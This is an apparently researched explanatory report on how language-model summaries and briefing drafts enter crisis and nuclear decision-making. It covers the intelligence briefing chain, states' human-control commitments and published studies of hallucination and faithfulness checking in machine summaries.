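# Language-model summaries and briefing drafts in crisis decision-making

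## How a crisis briefing is made and where language models enter it

A crisis briefing is a short text or talk from which a senior official learns what has happened, what it might mean and what the options are. Presidents, ministers and commanders see very little of the underlying material. An intelligence service or headquarters receives more satellite images, intercepted messages, diplomatic cables and accounts from human agents than any one person could go through. A chain of people therefore condenses them, each working mainly from what the previous person wrote. Some of those people now use large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which produces text by predicting it piece by piece. A model can condense a stack of source reports (the documents that a summary draws on) or write a briefing draft, which a person is then supposed to correct and approve.

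A nuclear crisis is the hardest case. States run their nuclear weapons through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of an attack, carry the leader's orders and direct the forces. Several governments have promised that a human will always decide whether to use these weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, welcomes those promises but thinks they distract from a harder problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), he argues that AI in and around NC3 may give leaders false confidence in the information that reaches them.

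### From the satellite image to the decision

Take an invented report about a nuclear-armed state:

> Two mobile missile units left garrison on Tuesday. They are unlikely (20 to 45%) to be preparing for use; an exercise was announced in May. Confidence is low because cloud blocked imagery for 36 hours. One agency dissents and judges preparation likely.

The percentages are the range American analysts attach to the word "unlikely", and "confidence" describes the strength of the evidence rather than the likelihood of the event. Those 43 words are already far removed from anything a sensor recorded. Titles and procedures differ between countries and agencies, and outsiders cannot see the details, but a simplified American version of the chain would run roughly like this.

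A satellite passes over a garrison on Tuesday, and an imagery interpreter counts the vehicles and finds two units gone. Cloud then covers the site. The interpreter writes perhaps a page, with times, coordinates, the quality of each image and a comparison with last week's images, and a shift supervisor releases it. The report usually leaves out the images themselves, along with most of what the interpreter looked at and thought normal.

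The page goes to a watch officer in an operations centre that runs day and night. The officer reads the incoming messages, and the job is largely to select what to log. Most messages don't go in the log. The officer gives this one two lines, leaving out the coordinates and the notes on image quality, and phones somebody senior. The senior officer on the shift is responsible for the log.

Next, an analyst works out what the departure means. OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies*, citing Politico, describes CIA officers doing this by piecing together snippets from human spies and covert tools. Here the analyst considers the empty garrison alongside the exercise announcement, a few intercepts and the country's past behavior, and settles on "unlikely". The analyst's draft leaves out most of the evidence, along with the explanations the analyst considered and rejected,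 and a manager signs it.

The draft then goes to the other agencies concerned with the subject. Each can agree, ask for different wording or register a dissent. Each agency is responsible for its own position, and the issuing office is responsible for the text. An argument that took all afternoon is reduced to one sentence about one agency, and readers can't tell from it whether the dissenters have different evidence or interpret the same evidence differently. An editor cuts the rest to length to produce the four sentences above.

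Somebody on the official's own staff has to fit this report and perhaps a dozen others onto a page, or into ten minutes of talk, so the 43 words may be cut to fifteen. A senior aide approves the page. A human briefer has one advantage over paper, which is that the official can ask how sure the analysts are, and a good briefer will know or will find out. The official then makes the decision and takes responsibility for it, probably without having seen anything the interpreter or the watch officer wrote.

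Shanahan lists five functions of nuclear command in American doctrine, two of which cover most of this chain. Situation monitoring includes collecting, assessing and passing on information, and decision-making includes review and consultation. A language model could be used at almost any step, to sort the watch officer's message traffic, draft the analyst's judgement, shorten the coordinated text or write the official's page. The same people could still sign off at each step.

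### Minutes and days

How much of this chain operates depends on the time available. Shanahan estimates that leaders would have only minutes to decide under launch on warning, where a state fires before the incoming missiles land. In other scenarios they may have days or weeks.

When a decision must be made in minutes, there is hardly any briefing chain. A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, a submarine-launched one can take less, and detection and checking use up part of that time. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe early-warning systems in which rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory, and human operators then validate the result. The report they send up is closer to a completed form than to an essay. It gives the number of missiles, where they came from, where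 they are heading, and whether the operators believe the warning, which leaves little for a language model to write.

Text written earlier does reach the leader in those minutes. Staff wrote the menu of strike options long before, and earlier briefings shaped the view of the adversary that the leader brings to the conference call. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), an account of a February 2026 roundtable of more than 60 specialists, lists eight places where AI could enter the nuclear enterprise. One is planning, where the participants had in mind systems that draft and audit operational plans. Another is advice for the President.

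Written summaries have the most influence in longer crises. During the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, sent ships to intercept Soviet cargoes and exchanged letters with Khrushchev. Officials make such decisions from written documents over hours, with time for several rounds of drafting. None of these decisions launches a weapon, but each changes what the adversary's own watch officers see. If a bad summary of the invented report persuaded a government to put its bombers on alert, the adversary's satellites would detect the change, and an exercise could turn into a real confrontation.

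### How a language model writes a summary

The user gives the model an instruction ("summarise these reports in 50 words for the minister") and the text of the reports. The model turns both into numbers and calculates, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the summary ends. The probabilities come from training on a huge amount of writing, and then on examples and ratings that teach the model what people accept as a good answer. Many recent models also write intermediate notes in the same way before they answer.

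The basic procedure doesn't compare the finished sentence with the source report. A developer can add that check as a separate step, often using a second model. The choice of word is also usually partly random. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that where the invented report has "unlikely", a model gives that word a probability of 80%, "possible" 15% and "doubtful" 5%. Any single draft will probably keep the original word, but over ten independent drafts the chance that at least one has "possible" is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. Operators can set the software to take the most probable word each time, which makes the output more consistent but no more accurate.

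A crisis produces more text than a staff will want to feed to a model at once, so many systems first search for passages that look relevant and give the model only those. If the search misses the cable that announced the exercise, the model can't include it in the summary, however carefully the summary is written.

A summary can be extractive, copying whole sentences from the source, or abstractive, composing new ones. Older software mostly produced extractive summaries, while language models write abstractive ones unless instructed otherwise. Even when a model presents text as a quotation, it has generated that text afresh, so the wording may differ from the original unless another program checks it.

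An extract can mislead only through what it selects and how it arranges it, whereas a composed summary can also misstate the source. Suppose an extract consists of two sentences from the invented report: "Two mobile missile units left garrison on Tuesday. One agency dissents and judges preparation likely." Every word is authentic, but a minister who read only that would be alarmed and would not know about the majority view or the exercise. A composed version might read, "Two mobile missile units have left garrison, most likely for an exercise announced in May, though cloud has limited imagery." This reads better and covers more, but it omits the dissent and includes a claim that no analyst made. The report gives the exercise as a reason to doubt preparation for use, but no analyst estimated how likely it was that the exercise explained the movement.

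### What the nuclear promises cover

The Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, collects the public commitments in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026. The overview covers seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, leaving out Israel and North Korea. The commitments differ more than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests, especially in whether they cover the information a decision is based on.

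| State | Public wording | Does it mention informing the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | National report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT): a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Defence AI strategy, June 2022: "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Not there, but yes in a joint paper with the US and France, August 2022 |
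| France | The same joint paper, which France cited again in its 2026 national report | Yes |
| Russia | 2026 national report, in unofficial translation: human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" | No |
| China | Joint statement with the US, November 2024: "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| India | Statement of February 2026: nuclear decisions "will remain under human control" | No |
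| Pakistan | Supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Not there, but yes in a 2024 summit document that Pakistan endorsed |

The American formula is among the broadest because it requires human involvement in informing decisions as well as executing them. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 used nearly the same words, and the Trump administration repeated the commitment in 2026. Other American texts promise less. The clause that the Arms Control Association quotes from the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 calls for "positive human actions in execution" of the President's decisions, but doesn't mention informing them. Shanahan notes that the joint paper of August 2022 never mentions AI, and that the State Department's declaration on military AI included a similar sentence in draft, but the final version doesn't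 refer to nuclear weapons.

It is also unclear what a human in the loop for *informing* would have to do. The Pentagon's 2012 definition, which the Association cites, covers weapons, where a human operator selects the target and authorises the attack. No comparable definition exists for briefings. A staff officer who reads every source report and rewrites the machine's draft is in the loop, but on a loose reading so is one who skims the draft and approves it. The Association found no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines on how states may use AI tools in nuclear operations.

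These commitments do not forbid using AI to supply information either. US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, wants to use it this way. In its 2025 posture statement, as quoted by Mishra and Reiner, it promises to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and, in the same passage, to keep a human in the loop. The two promises are compatible because the President holds the authority, the staff informs the President, and software may help the staff. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review did not mention AI, but it already promised new technology for information display and data analysis to support presidential decisions.

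US-Chinese diplomacy on military AI has advanced a little since the summer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would cover much more than nuclear weapons, but it is one official's account of a meeting, and "involved" is a weak word. The precedent is not encouraging either, because the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) calls it unclear whether the two countries have taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement.

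### What governments have disclosed

The most concrete disclosure comes from the CIA, whose deputy director, Michael Ellis, spoke on 9 April 2026 at an event of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) gives the fullest account. Ellis said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. He also announced AI "coworkers" inside the agency's analytic platforms. He said these would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards", but would not do the analysts' thinking. They would also sort material and flag trends for analysts to review. He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

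It is unclear how much humans were involved in that first report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written "without human involvement", and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relies on Politico, calls it fully autonomous. Defense One, which had a reporter at the event, says only that AI generated it. These descriptions can both be true, since a machine can write every word of a text that a person commissioned and then reviewed. None of the three accounts gives the report's subject, its readers, the model that wrote it or the checks made before anyone relied on it. It may have been a trial on a minor topic.

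The plan matters more than the first report because it concerns routine work. Of the steps described above, Ellis's list covers the watch officer's sorting, the analyst's drafting and much of the editing. The key judgements are the sentences at the top of an assessment, the ones that a busy official reads and a briefer repeats. Semafor reports a two-year timetable for all of the agency's analytic platforms.

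The CIA's publications are consistent with this account but do not confirm its details. *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), an article in the agency's journal, calls for research to start on concepts that depend on AI's ability to combine large and varied datasets, and acknowledges that the technology still has limitations. The agency's director told an audience of technology companies in June that the CIA could not wait for a risk-free approach and would "experiment, and course correct" (Ratcliffe, 2026, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*). He insisted that good intelligence will always require human judgement, and did not mention the AI-written report.

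Defence staffs have disclosed more about systems that process sensor data than about systems that help with writing. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a system at the North American air defence command that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture, and Israel's Gospel, which turns battlefield data into tactical recommendations. Neither system summarises text for commanders. Shanahan reported in September 2025 that US federal agencies were piloting generative AI tools and that some departments had approved models adapted for government use. He names problem scoping and mission analysis, both ordinary staff work, as military uses of language models that could feed into nuclear decisions. Hansell (2026), the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security, told a House subcommittee in April that adopting AI was a "no-fail mission" for the defence intelligence agencies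 and that many specifics of the budget request were classified.

It is not publicly known whether any nuclear command uses a language model to write or condense its briefings. Experts also disagree on how to describe what is known. In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Five months later, the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable assumed that AI was already in parts of NC3. Much of this disagreement probably comes from different definitions of AI. Mishra and Reiner count rule-based warning software and predictive maintenance as AI, and by that definition NC3 has used AI for decades. They also call the systems now going into NC3 narrow in scope, which would exclude a general-purpose language model.

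AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* concludes that militaries are adopting AI quickly but not for nuclear decisions, and that authoritarian leaders are the least likely to hand such decisions over. That may well be right about who has authority, but AI can still influence nuclear decisions indirectly. An assessment that an intelligence agency drafted with a model's help for a conventional purpose can feed into nuclear planning without any label showing its origin, and Shanahan thinks leaders may not know that AI has shaped their view of events. There may be more such routes in future, because the Pentagon plans to integrate its nuclear and conventional command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, from July 2026.

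Shanahan proposes requiring officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He also called the language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis in nuclear decision-making. Models have improved a good deal since then, so that judgment needs to be tested again, although the Association was still quoting it in July. The case for disclosure does not depend on it, because readers may want to question even a very good draft differently if they know a model helped write it.

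### The case for using them

Intelligence officials most often argue for language models by pointing to the volume of material. Human spies and their tools collect more than analysts can read, and Semafor reports that the CIA's assistants are meant to speed up its analysis and to keep ahead of China. A watch officer who logs one message in fifty will leave out some by mistake. A model that processes all fifty may catch one of those mistakes, and it is fairer to compare it with human readers, who also miss things, than with an ideal reader.

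Speed is a more contested benefit. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, writes that advances in AI could improve how warning information is processed, verified and presented. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* goes further, arguing that a president with only a few minutes to decide can weigh very little, so a tool that estimated the military effects and civilian deaths of alternative strikes might allow a more careful choice than is possible today, even if hours with human advisers would be better. This is a serious argument, but it is about a tool that calculates the consequences of options, and it lends little support to machine-written prose, which has hardly any place in those minutes.

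Over hours and days, speed is less obviously valuable. A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that delay can itself calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels is slower and more restrained. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, from September 2026, warns that AI-enabled warfare will leave less time for judgement and that commanders under pressure may get menus of options generated by algorithms. Much also depends on how staff use the time they save. If a model cuts the drafting of a summary from an hour to five minutes, the analyst can spend the other 55 minutes on the source reports, or the office can ask for twelve summaries in the same hour, as offices under pressure tend to do.

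Watch staff also get tired, because they work through the night and a crisis can last for weeks. By the tenth day, the realistic alternative to a model's summary is one written at four in the morning by an officer who also drops caveats and misreads dates. A model's output does not get worse as the night goes on, but the officer who has to check it is just as tired, and finding the one wrong word in a fluent text may be no easier at that hour than writing the summary from scratch.

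## Invented and altered statements in machine summaries

Suppose a model summarizes the invented report and writes that the two missile units "returned to garrison". This contradicts the report, in which they left, and anyone who compares the two texts can see it. Now suppose the model changes "left garrison" to "moved to launch positions". Nothing in the report contradicts this, because it gives no destination. With cloud over the site for 36 hours, the analysts may not have known one. The model invented the destination, which is probably the detail a minister would care about most.

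A summary can also add something true that the report doesn't mention, such as the fact that mobile units can fire from outside their base. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of machine summaries that people checked by hand, labels such additions "benign". It labels the contradiction "intrinsic" and the invented destination "extrinsic", and uses "questionable" for statements on which readers are likely to disagree.

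The label "benign" for added statements suits a news summary better than an intelligence briefing. The minister will assume that an added sentence came from the agency, but it came from the model's training data, which ends at a certain date. If the state has changed its missiles or habits since then, the addition is out of date, and checking the source report won't reveal this because the report doesn't cover the matter.

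A summary can be faithful to its source and still be wrong. If the imagery interpreter miscounted the vehicles, a faithful summary will repeat the miscount. A summary can also be unfaithful when what it says is true. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage in which water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless counts as a hallucination, although the statement is true. This matters when a report contains a surprising detail, such as a missile type that nobody expected at that garrison. If a model replaces it with the usual type, the reader loses the new information.

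Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, use a finer list from earlier research, which sorts errors by the part of the sentence that is wrong. "Three units" gets the actors wrong, "returned" gets the action wrong, and "on Thursday" gets the circumstances wrong. "Left garrison for an exercise" is a linkage error, because it connects two facts that the report states separately. Linkage errors are hard to find because every name and date in the sentence matches the source.

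### Counting claims

To measure faithfulness, researchers usually split a summary into single claims, compare each claim with the source, and divide the number of supported claims by the total. For example, they could apply this method to a summary used earlier: "Two mobile missile units have left garrison, most likely for an exercise announced in May, though cloud has limited imagery."

| Claim | What the source report has | Supported? |
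|---|---|---|
| Two mobile missile units have left garrison | The same | Yes |
| There was an announcement in May of an exercise | The same | Yes |
| The units most likely left for that exercise | No estimate of how likely this is | No |
| Cloud has limited imagery | Cloud blocked imagery for 36 hours | Yes |

Three of the four claims have support, so the summary scores 75%. A strict checker might also reject the fourth claim, because "limited" is weaker than "blocked", which would lower the score to 50%.

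The score also depends on how finely one divides the summary into claims. If the first claim is split in two ("two units have left garrison" and "they are mobile missile units"), the summary scores four out of five, or 80%, without any change to its wording. Every claim has the same weight, so a wrong weekday lowers the score as much as an invented launch position. Leaving out the dissent doesn't lower the score, because the method checks only the claims the summary contains.

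Other tests count the summaries that contain at least one unsupported statement, which can give a very different result from counting individual claims. If a model writes summaries of 20 claims each and makes one mistake in every summary, 5% of its claims are unsupported, but 100% of its summaries contain an unsupported claim. A published "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

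### Where people and models disagree about an error

Researchers grade automatic checkers against human labels, so the grades depend on the quality of the labels. Eleven people, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, labelled the FaithBench summaries. When they worked alone, they sometimes agreed no better than chance. After discussion, their agreement reached 0.75 for the clear cases, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but was only 0.58 when "questionable" was a category of its own.

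Most benchmarks treat a summary as faithful only if every sentence is, but Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people approve a summary when most of it is right. They used five open models to score each sentence in four collections of summaries that already had human labels. They compared those labels with each summary's lowest sentence score, which follows the benchmarks' rule, and with its average score. The human labels tracked the average more closely for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two.

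All five models flagged at least one sentence in some summaries that people had approved. These made up 2% of the approved summaries in one collection, 7% and 14% in two others, and 40% in a fourth. A reviewer checked 78 of the flagged sentences against the sources and found that 61 were unsupported. The sample is small, but it suggests that errors survive even when people are reading specifically to find them.

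Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, came to a similar conclusion using a different method. They had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for unsupported statements in 1,835 news summaries. The two models agreed with each other on more than 90% of the summaries, and the models and the human label all agreed on about 83 to 85%. Two of the researchers then reread 141 disputed cases. Both models had contradicted the human label in 84 of these, and the researchers sided with the models in 70 of the 84.

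That result probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers could see each model's explanation and the exact words it objected to, while the human label came with no explanation. Even so, the two studies together make it hard to treat human approval as proof that a summary is free of errors. Benchmarks built on such labels may understate how often summaries go wrong, and they may penalise a checker for finding errors that the annotators missed.

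### Error rates in recent tests

*Faithful by Design* (2026) tested how faithfully GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize single documents, using records of clinical trials. One annotator graded 51 pairs of outputs on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The outputs scored lowest on unsupported claims, with a mean of 1.55, and all three models regularly added claims that were not in the trial record. Summaries written for patients scored slightly worse on this than the others, perhaps because plain language needs more paraphrase and inference. Ministers without a technical background also need plain language. Because the test used only one annotator and few outputs, it is better evidence of the kinds of error that occur than of their frequency.

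Vectara, which sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, publishes a leaderboard showing the share of each model's summaries that the company's own detector marks as unfaithful. The version launched in late 2025 uses more than 7,700 articles, the longest about 32,000 tokens, or very roughly 24,000 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

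The articles behind these numbers aren't public, which keeps them out of training data but also stops outsiders from checking the results. The detector can miss errors and raise false alarms, and both affect the leaderboard figure. False alarms can make up no more than the 3.3% reported for one model's summaries, but another model's style might set off many more. Vectara also has a commercial interest in leading models doing badly on its benchmark.

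Even so, the models built for heavy reasoning did worse than a small, fast one. Vectara instructs the model to use only the passage and not to infer anything, so a model that draws a sensible conclusion fails. This may explain part of the gap. The strict rule seems right for intelligence work, because "most likely for an exercise" is also a sensible conclusion, and no analyst had reached it. A staff that buys the model with the best scores on general tests may not be getting the most faithful summariser.

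Vectara found higher rates of invented or altered statements in summaries of long articles than of short ones, and in summaries of complex articles, such as technical manuals, than of simple ones. The best independent test on difficult material is *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), which compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 with human writers. Its five datasets include very long documents, sets of several documents, and texts in 24 languages. Three annotators ranked each group of six summaries without knowing who or what had written them.

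The annotators ranked the human summary above any given model's in 66 to 90% of cases. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on faithfulness and informativeness, on a five-point scale, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the human writers on coherence. People reviewing drafts therefore can't assume that the summary that reads best is the most faithful to its source.

Some earlier studies concluded that human summarisers hallucinate more than models do. Liu and colleagues think those studies counted every addition as an error, although human writers often add context deliberately while models more often make it up. When they checked claims against outside knowledge with four automatic methods, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average. When they checked against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the models' average in one of the five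 datasets, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms.

Statements in a crisis briefing should also be tested against the source alone. A desk officer's background knowledge may be excellent, but the minister should be able to tell it apart from what the report contains. The human advantage may not apply to desk officers, because Liu and colleagues compared the models with reference summaries, and nobody has shown that an officer at the end of a night shift would do as well as those summaries.

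*Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested answers to questions about a document collection rather than summaries, but this is closer to what staff do when they search a pile of cables. Twelve of 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both Gemini and ChatGPT, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites the passages it uses. With 10 to 15 answers per tool, those percentages are very rough. None of the figures above isolates cases where sources contradict one another, which are routine in an operations centre.

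All this evidence comes from news, science, law, medicine and business. In *On Large Language Models in National Security Applications*, Caballero and Jenkins (2024) describe two American uses much closer to crisis decision-making. Osiris, a CIA tool that thousands of analysts were using in 2024, writes annotated summaries of open-source material, and a prototype from a US Pacific Air Forces team condensed incoming mission reports for commanders. Caballero and Jenkins warn that hallucinations in summaries that inform senior decision-makers could be catastrophic in an armed conflict, but they give no error rates for either system. Military reports are often short and follow a fixed format, which should help a model, but they are also full of abbreviations and unit names that are rare in its training data, which should make errors more likely. Without a test on such reports, it is hard to say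 which effect is larger.

### The same source, summarised a hundred times

Testing only one summary can also mislead, because the model chooses words partly at random and may produce a different summary on the next run. A small difference early in a sentence can affect the rest of it. A draft that begins "Two missile units left garrison on" will probably continue with "Tuesday". If it begins "Two missile units left garrison for", the model has to continue with a destination or a purpose, and it is much more likely to invent one because the source report states neither.

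The output can still vary somewhat even when the software always picks the most probable word, because the load on a shared server can slightly change the rounding in the calculation, and that can change which of two almost equally probable words ranks first. The output may also change because the supplier updates the model or a search step retrieves different passages.

Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026) measured the variation in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*. They took 32 documents from each of three fields (news, medicine and law) and had three models write 100 summaries of each document, always with the same instruction and settings. They automatically scored how closely the meaning of each of the 28,800 summaries matched a reference summary, and used AlignScore to estimate how well the source document supported each one.

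Similarity in meaning was fairly stable from run to run, but factual support varied widely. For at least one news article per model, the best and worst summaries were about 0.99 apart on AlignScore, which runs from 0 to 1. On the medical and legal documents, the largest gaps were between 0.57 and 0.91. Each of these figures is the widest gap among 100 summaries of the least stable document. In a less extreme case, Gemma 3, generally the steadiest of the three models, averaged 0.48 on one news article, with a standard deviation of 0.29.

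There are two reasons not to apply these numbers to a government system. The models were tiny by current standards, with three to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and AlignScore is unreliable. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested AlignScore on four sets of human-labeled summaries. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries it caught and the share of sound ones it passed, was between 58 and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the swings that Bhatnagar and colleagues recorded may therefore come from AlignScore and not from the summaries, and they call for further study of the score.

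The mechanism applies to large models too, whatever the size of the effect. Two ministries could give the same report to the same model and receive summaries with different mistakes. Generating several drafts can also help staff notice errors, because a claim about launch positions stands out if only one of five drafts mentions it. Comparing drafts would not reveal an error that appears in all five, and people might even read the agreement as confirmation.

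### Twenty claims

Even a low error rate per claim can leave errors in many summaries. If a summary makes 20 claims and each independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of such summaries contain at least one error. At an error rate of 0.5% per claim, about 10% do (1 − 0.995²⁰). An official whose staff condenses twelve reports a day into summaries of this kind would receive about four with an error at the 2% rate and about one at the 0.5% rate.

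Both rates are illustrative, but the lower one is near Vectara's results. A model that fails on 10% of its summaries gets about 0.5% of its claims wrong, assuming 20 claims per summary and independent errors.

Errors in a summary may well not be independent. A model that confuses two units in the first sentence is likely to attach the wrong facts to them in the second and third. At 2% per claim, a summary of 20 claims contains 0.4 errors on average. Clustering doesn't change this average, but it concentrates the errors in fewer summaries. If errors always came in fours, 10% of summaries would contain errors, compared with 33% if errors were independent, but those 10% would be badly wrong.

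*Not Wrong, But Untrue* offers a little evidence that hallucinations cluster in some answers. The faulty answers averaged four hallucinations each for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, for a total of about 31 across 40 answers. If these had been scattered at random, about 54% of the answers would have contained at least one, but only 30% did. ChatGPT's hallucinations hardly clustered, so the degree of clustering probably varies between systems.

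When errors cluster in the same summary, a spot check is more likely to catch at least one of them. Suppose an editor has time to compare five of the 20 claims, chosen at random, with the source. If the summary contains one error, the editor has a 25% chance of finding it. If it contains four, the chance of finding at least one is about 72%. Finding one error is then a good reason to check all the other claims or discard the draft.

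Errors can also cluster across summaries. If a model misreads the abbreviation for a type of unit, it may do so in every report that mentions the unit that week. Twelve summaries would then agree with each other and all be wrong. The calculation above does not account for this because it assumes that errors in different claims are independent.

### Having a model check the claims

The counting method can also be used to check a summary before anyone reads it. A second program splits the summary into claims, compares each with the source and marks those without support for a person to review. Some systems check the whole summary at once instead. Tamber and colleagues, most of whom worked at Vectara, compared the two approaches on their four datasets. GPT-4o averaged 73% balanced accuracy when it checked claim by claim and about 77% when it checked whole summaries, and no method averaged as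 much as 78%. Splitting a summary shows the editor which claims to review, but it isn't necessarily more accurate, perhaps because a claim can lose its context when it stands alone.

The averages hide a wide range. The best checkers got more than 80% on three of the datasets. On FaithBench, which Bao and colleagues had built from cases where existing detectors disagreed, the best result was 69%. Tamber and colleagues raised this to 84% with a method called FaithJudge, which shows the checking model nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors already marked by people. The best version, using OpenAI's o3-mini, produced these results:

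| Human label | Summaries | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicted or invented statement | 396 | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 67 | 38 | 29 |
| Unsupported but true | 84 | 34 | 50 |
| Faithful | 203 | 27 | 176 |

FaithJudge caught 81% of the clearly faulty summaries and wrongly flagged 13% of the faithful ones. At these rates, it would catch about three of the four faulty summaries among the official's twelve and wrongly flag about one of the eight sound ones. That would be a real improvement for a staff with no time to check all twelve, but the official would receive the faulty summary it missed with a machine's clearance. FaithJudge also passed most of the additions that were unsupported but true, which should be flagged in a briefing. No staff will have nine corrected summaries of a cable that arrived an hour ago, so its performance without them is the more realistic guide,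 though the models in this test are now old.

Using two different checkers seems to help. Among the cases that Atasoy and colleagues reread, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had disagreed in 57, and the researchers sided with the model that had flagged an error in 51 of those. The sensible rule for a briefing office would be to review anything that either checker flags, though this would produce some extra false alarms and would not catch errors that both models miss. In 40 cases, both models had passed a summary that a human had labeled faulty, and the researchers found that the human label was right in 13 of them.

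Those were models from two different companies. A checker from the same family as the writer probably misses more of the same errors the writer does, because the two learned from similar data. None of these studies tested this directly by having a checker from the same family and one from another family look for the same model's errors. Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence. They used all five of their models as judges but left out each model's scores for its own summaries, because earlier research had found that models favour text resembling their own. When they included those scores, whether the human or the model ranked higher changed for some combinations of model and quality. This is evidence of a bias in ratings. It is reasonable to suspect that the same bias makes a model overlook a launch position it invented, but this should be tested.

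Even when the same model writes and checks a summary, it helps to do the two steps in separate sessions. Lee and colleagues built a loop in which a model scores a summary, edits it if the score is less than perfect, and scores it again, for up to five rounds. They ran each step in a fresh session. When they tried scoring and editing in one session, the editing success rate fell sharply. Repeated rounds produced more faithful summaries than a single round, according to automatic measures.

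Automatic correction is riskier than automatic flagging. Lee and colleagues report success rates as high as 98.6%, for Llama 3.3, but they count any change to a faulty summary as a success, whether or not the change was right. The edited summaries also shared less wording with the human reference summaries than the originals did, so the edits may have removed useful content along with the errors. A flag prompts an editor to check a phrase such as "moved to launch positions" against the source report, whereas a silent correction may introduce new mistakes and hides where the original problem was.

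## Caveats, dissent and sourcing that summaries leave out

The checks described so far test only the claims that a summary contains, so a summary can pass every one of them and still give a minister the wrong idea. Here are two faithful summaries of the invented report:

> Two mobile missile units left garrison on Tuesday. They are unlikely (20 to 45%) to be preparing for use. Confidence is low because of cloud cover. One agency dissents and judges preparation likely.

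> Two mobile missile units left garrison on Tuesday. They are unlikely (20 to 45%) to be preparing for use; an exercise was announced in May. Confidence is low because of cloud cover.

Both summaries contain only supported claims, but the first leaves out the exercise, so the minister has no harmless explanation for the movement and more reason for alarm. The second leaves out the dissent, so the minister has less reason for alarm than the full report would give.

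Coverage is the share of a source's decision-relevant items that the summary keeps. Suppose the report has six such items: the movement, the likelihood, the exercise, the low confidence, the cloud and the dissent. Each of the two summaries keeps five, which gives both a coverage of 83%. But their omissions push the minister in opposite directions, so a coverage score is of little use without a list of what is missing.

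### Deciding what is relevant

Somebody has to draw up that list of six first, and what belongs on it depends on the reader. A minister deciding whether to raise an alert level needs the dissent, while the officer who schedules satellites mostly needs the 36-hour gap and could do without the announcement in May. The list also can't include anything the report's writers left out. The invented report doesn't name whoever announced the exercise, so the minister can't tell whether it was a public statement by the state's defence ministry, which might be cover for a real deployment, or an invitation to foreign observers, which would be harder to fake.

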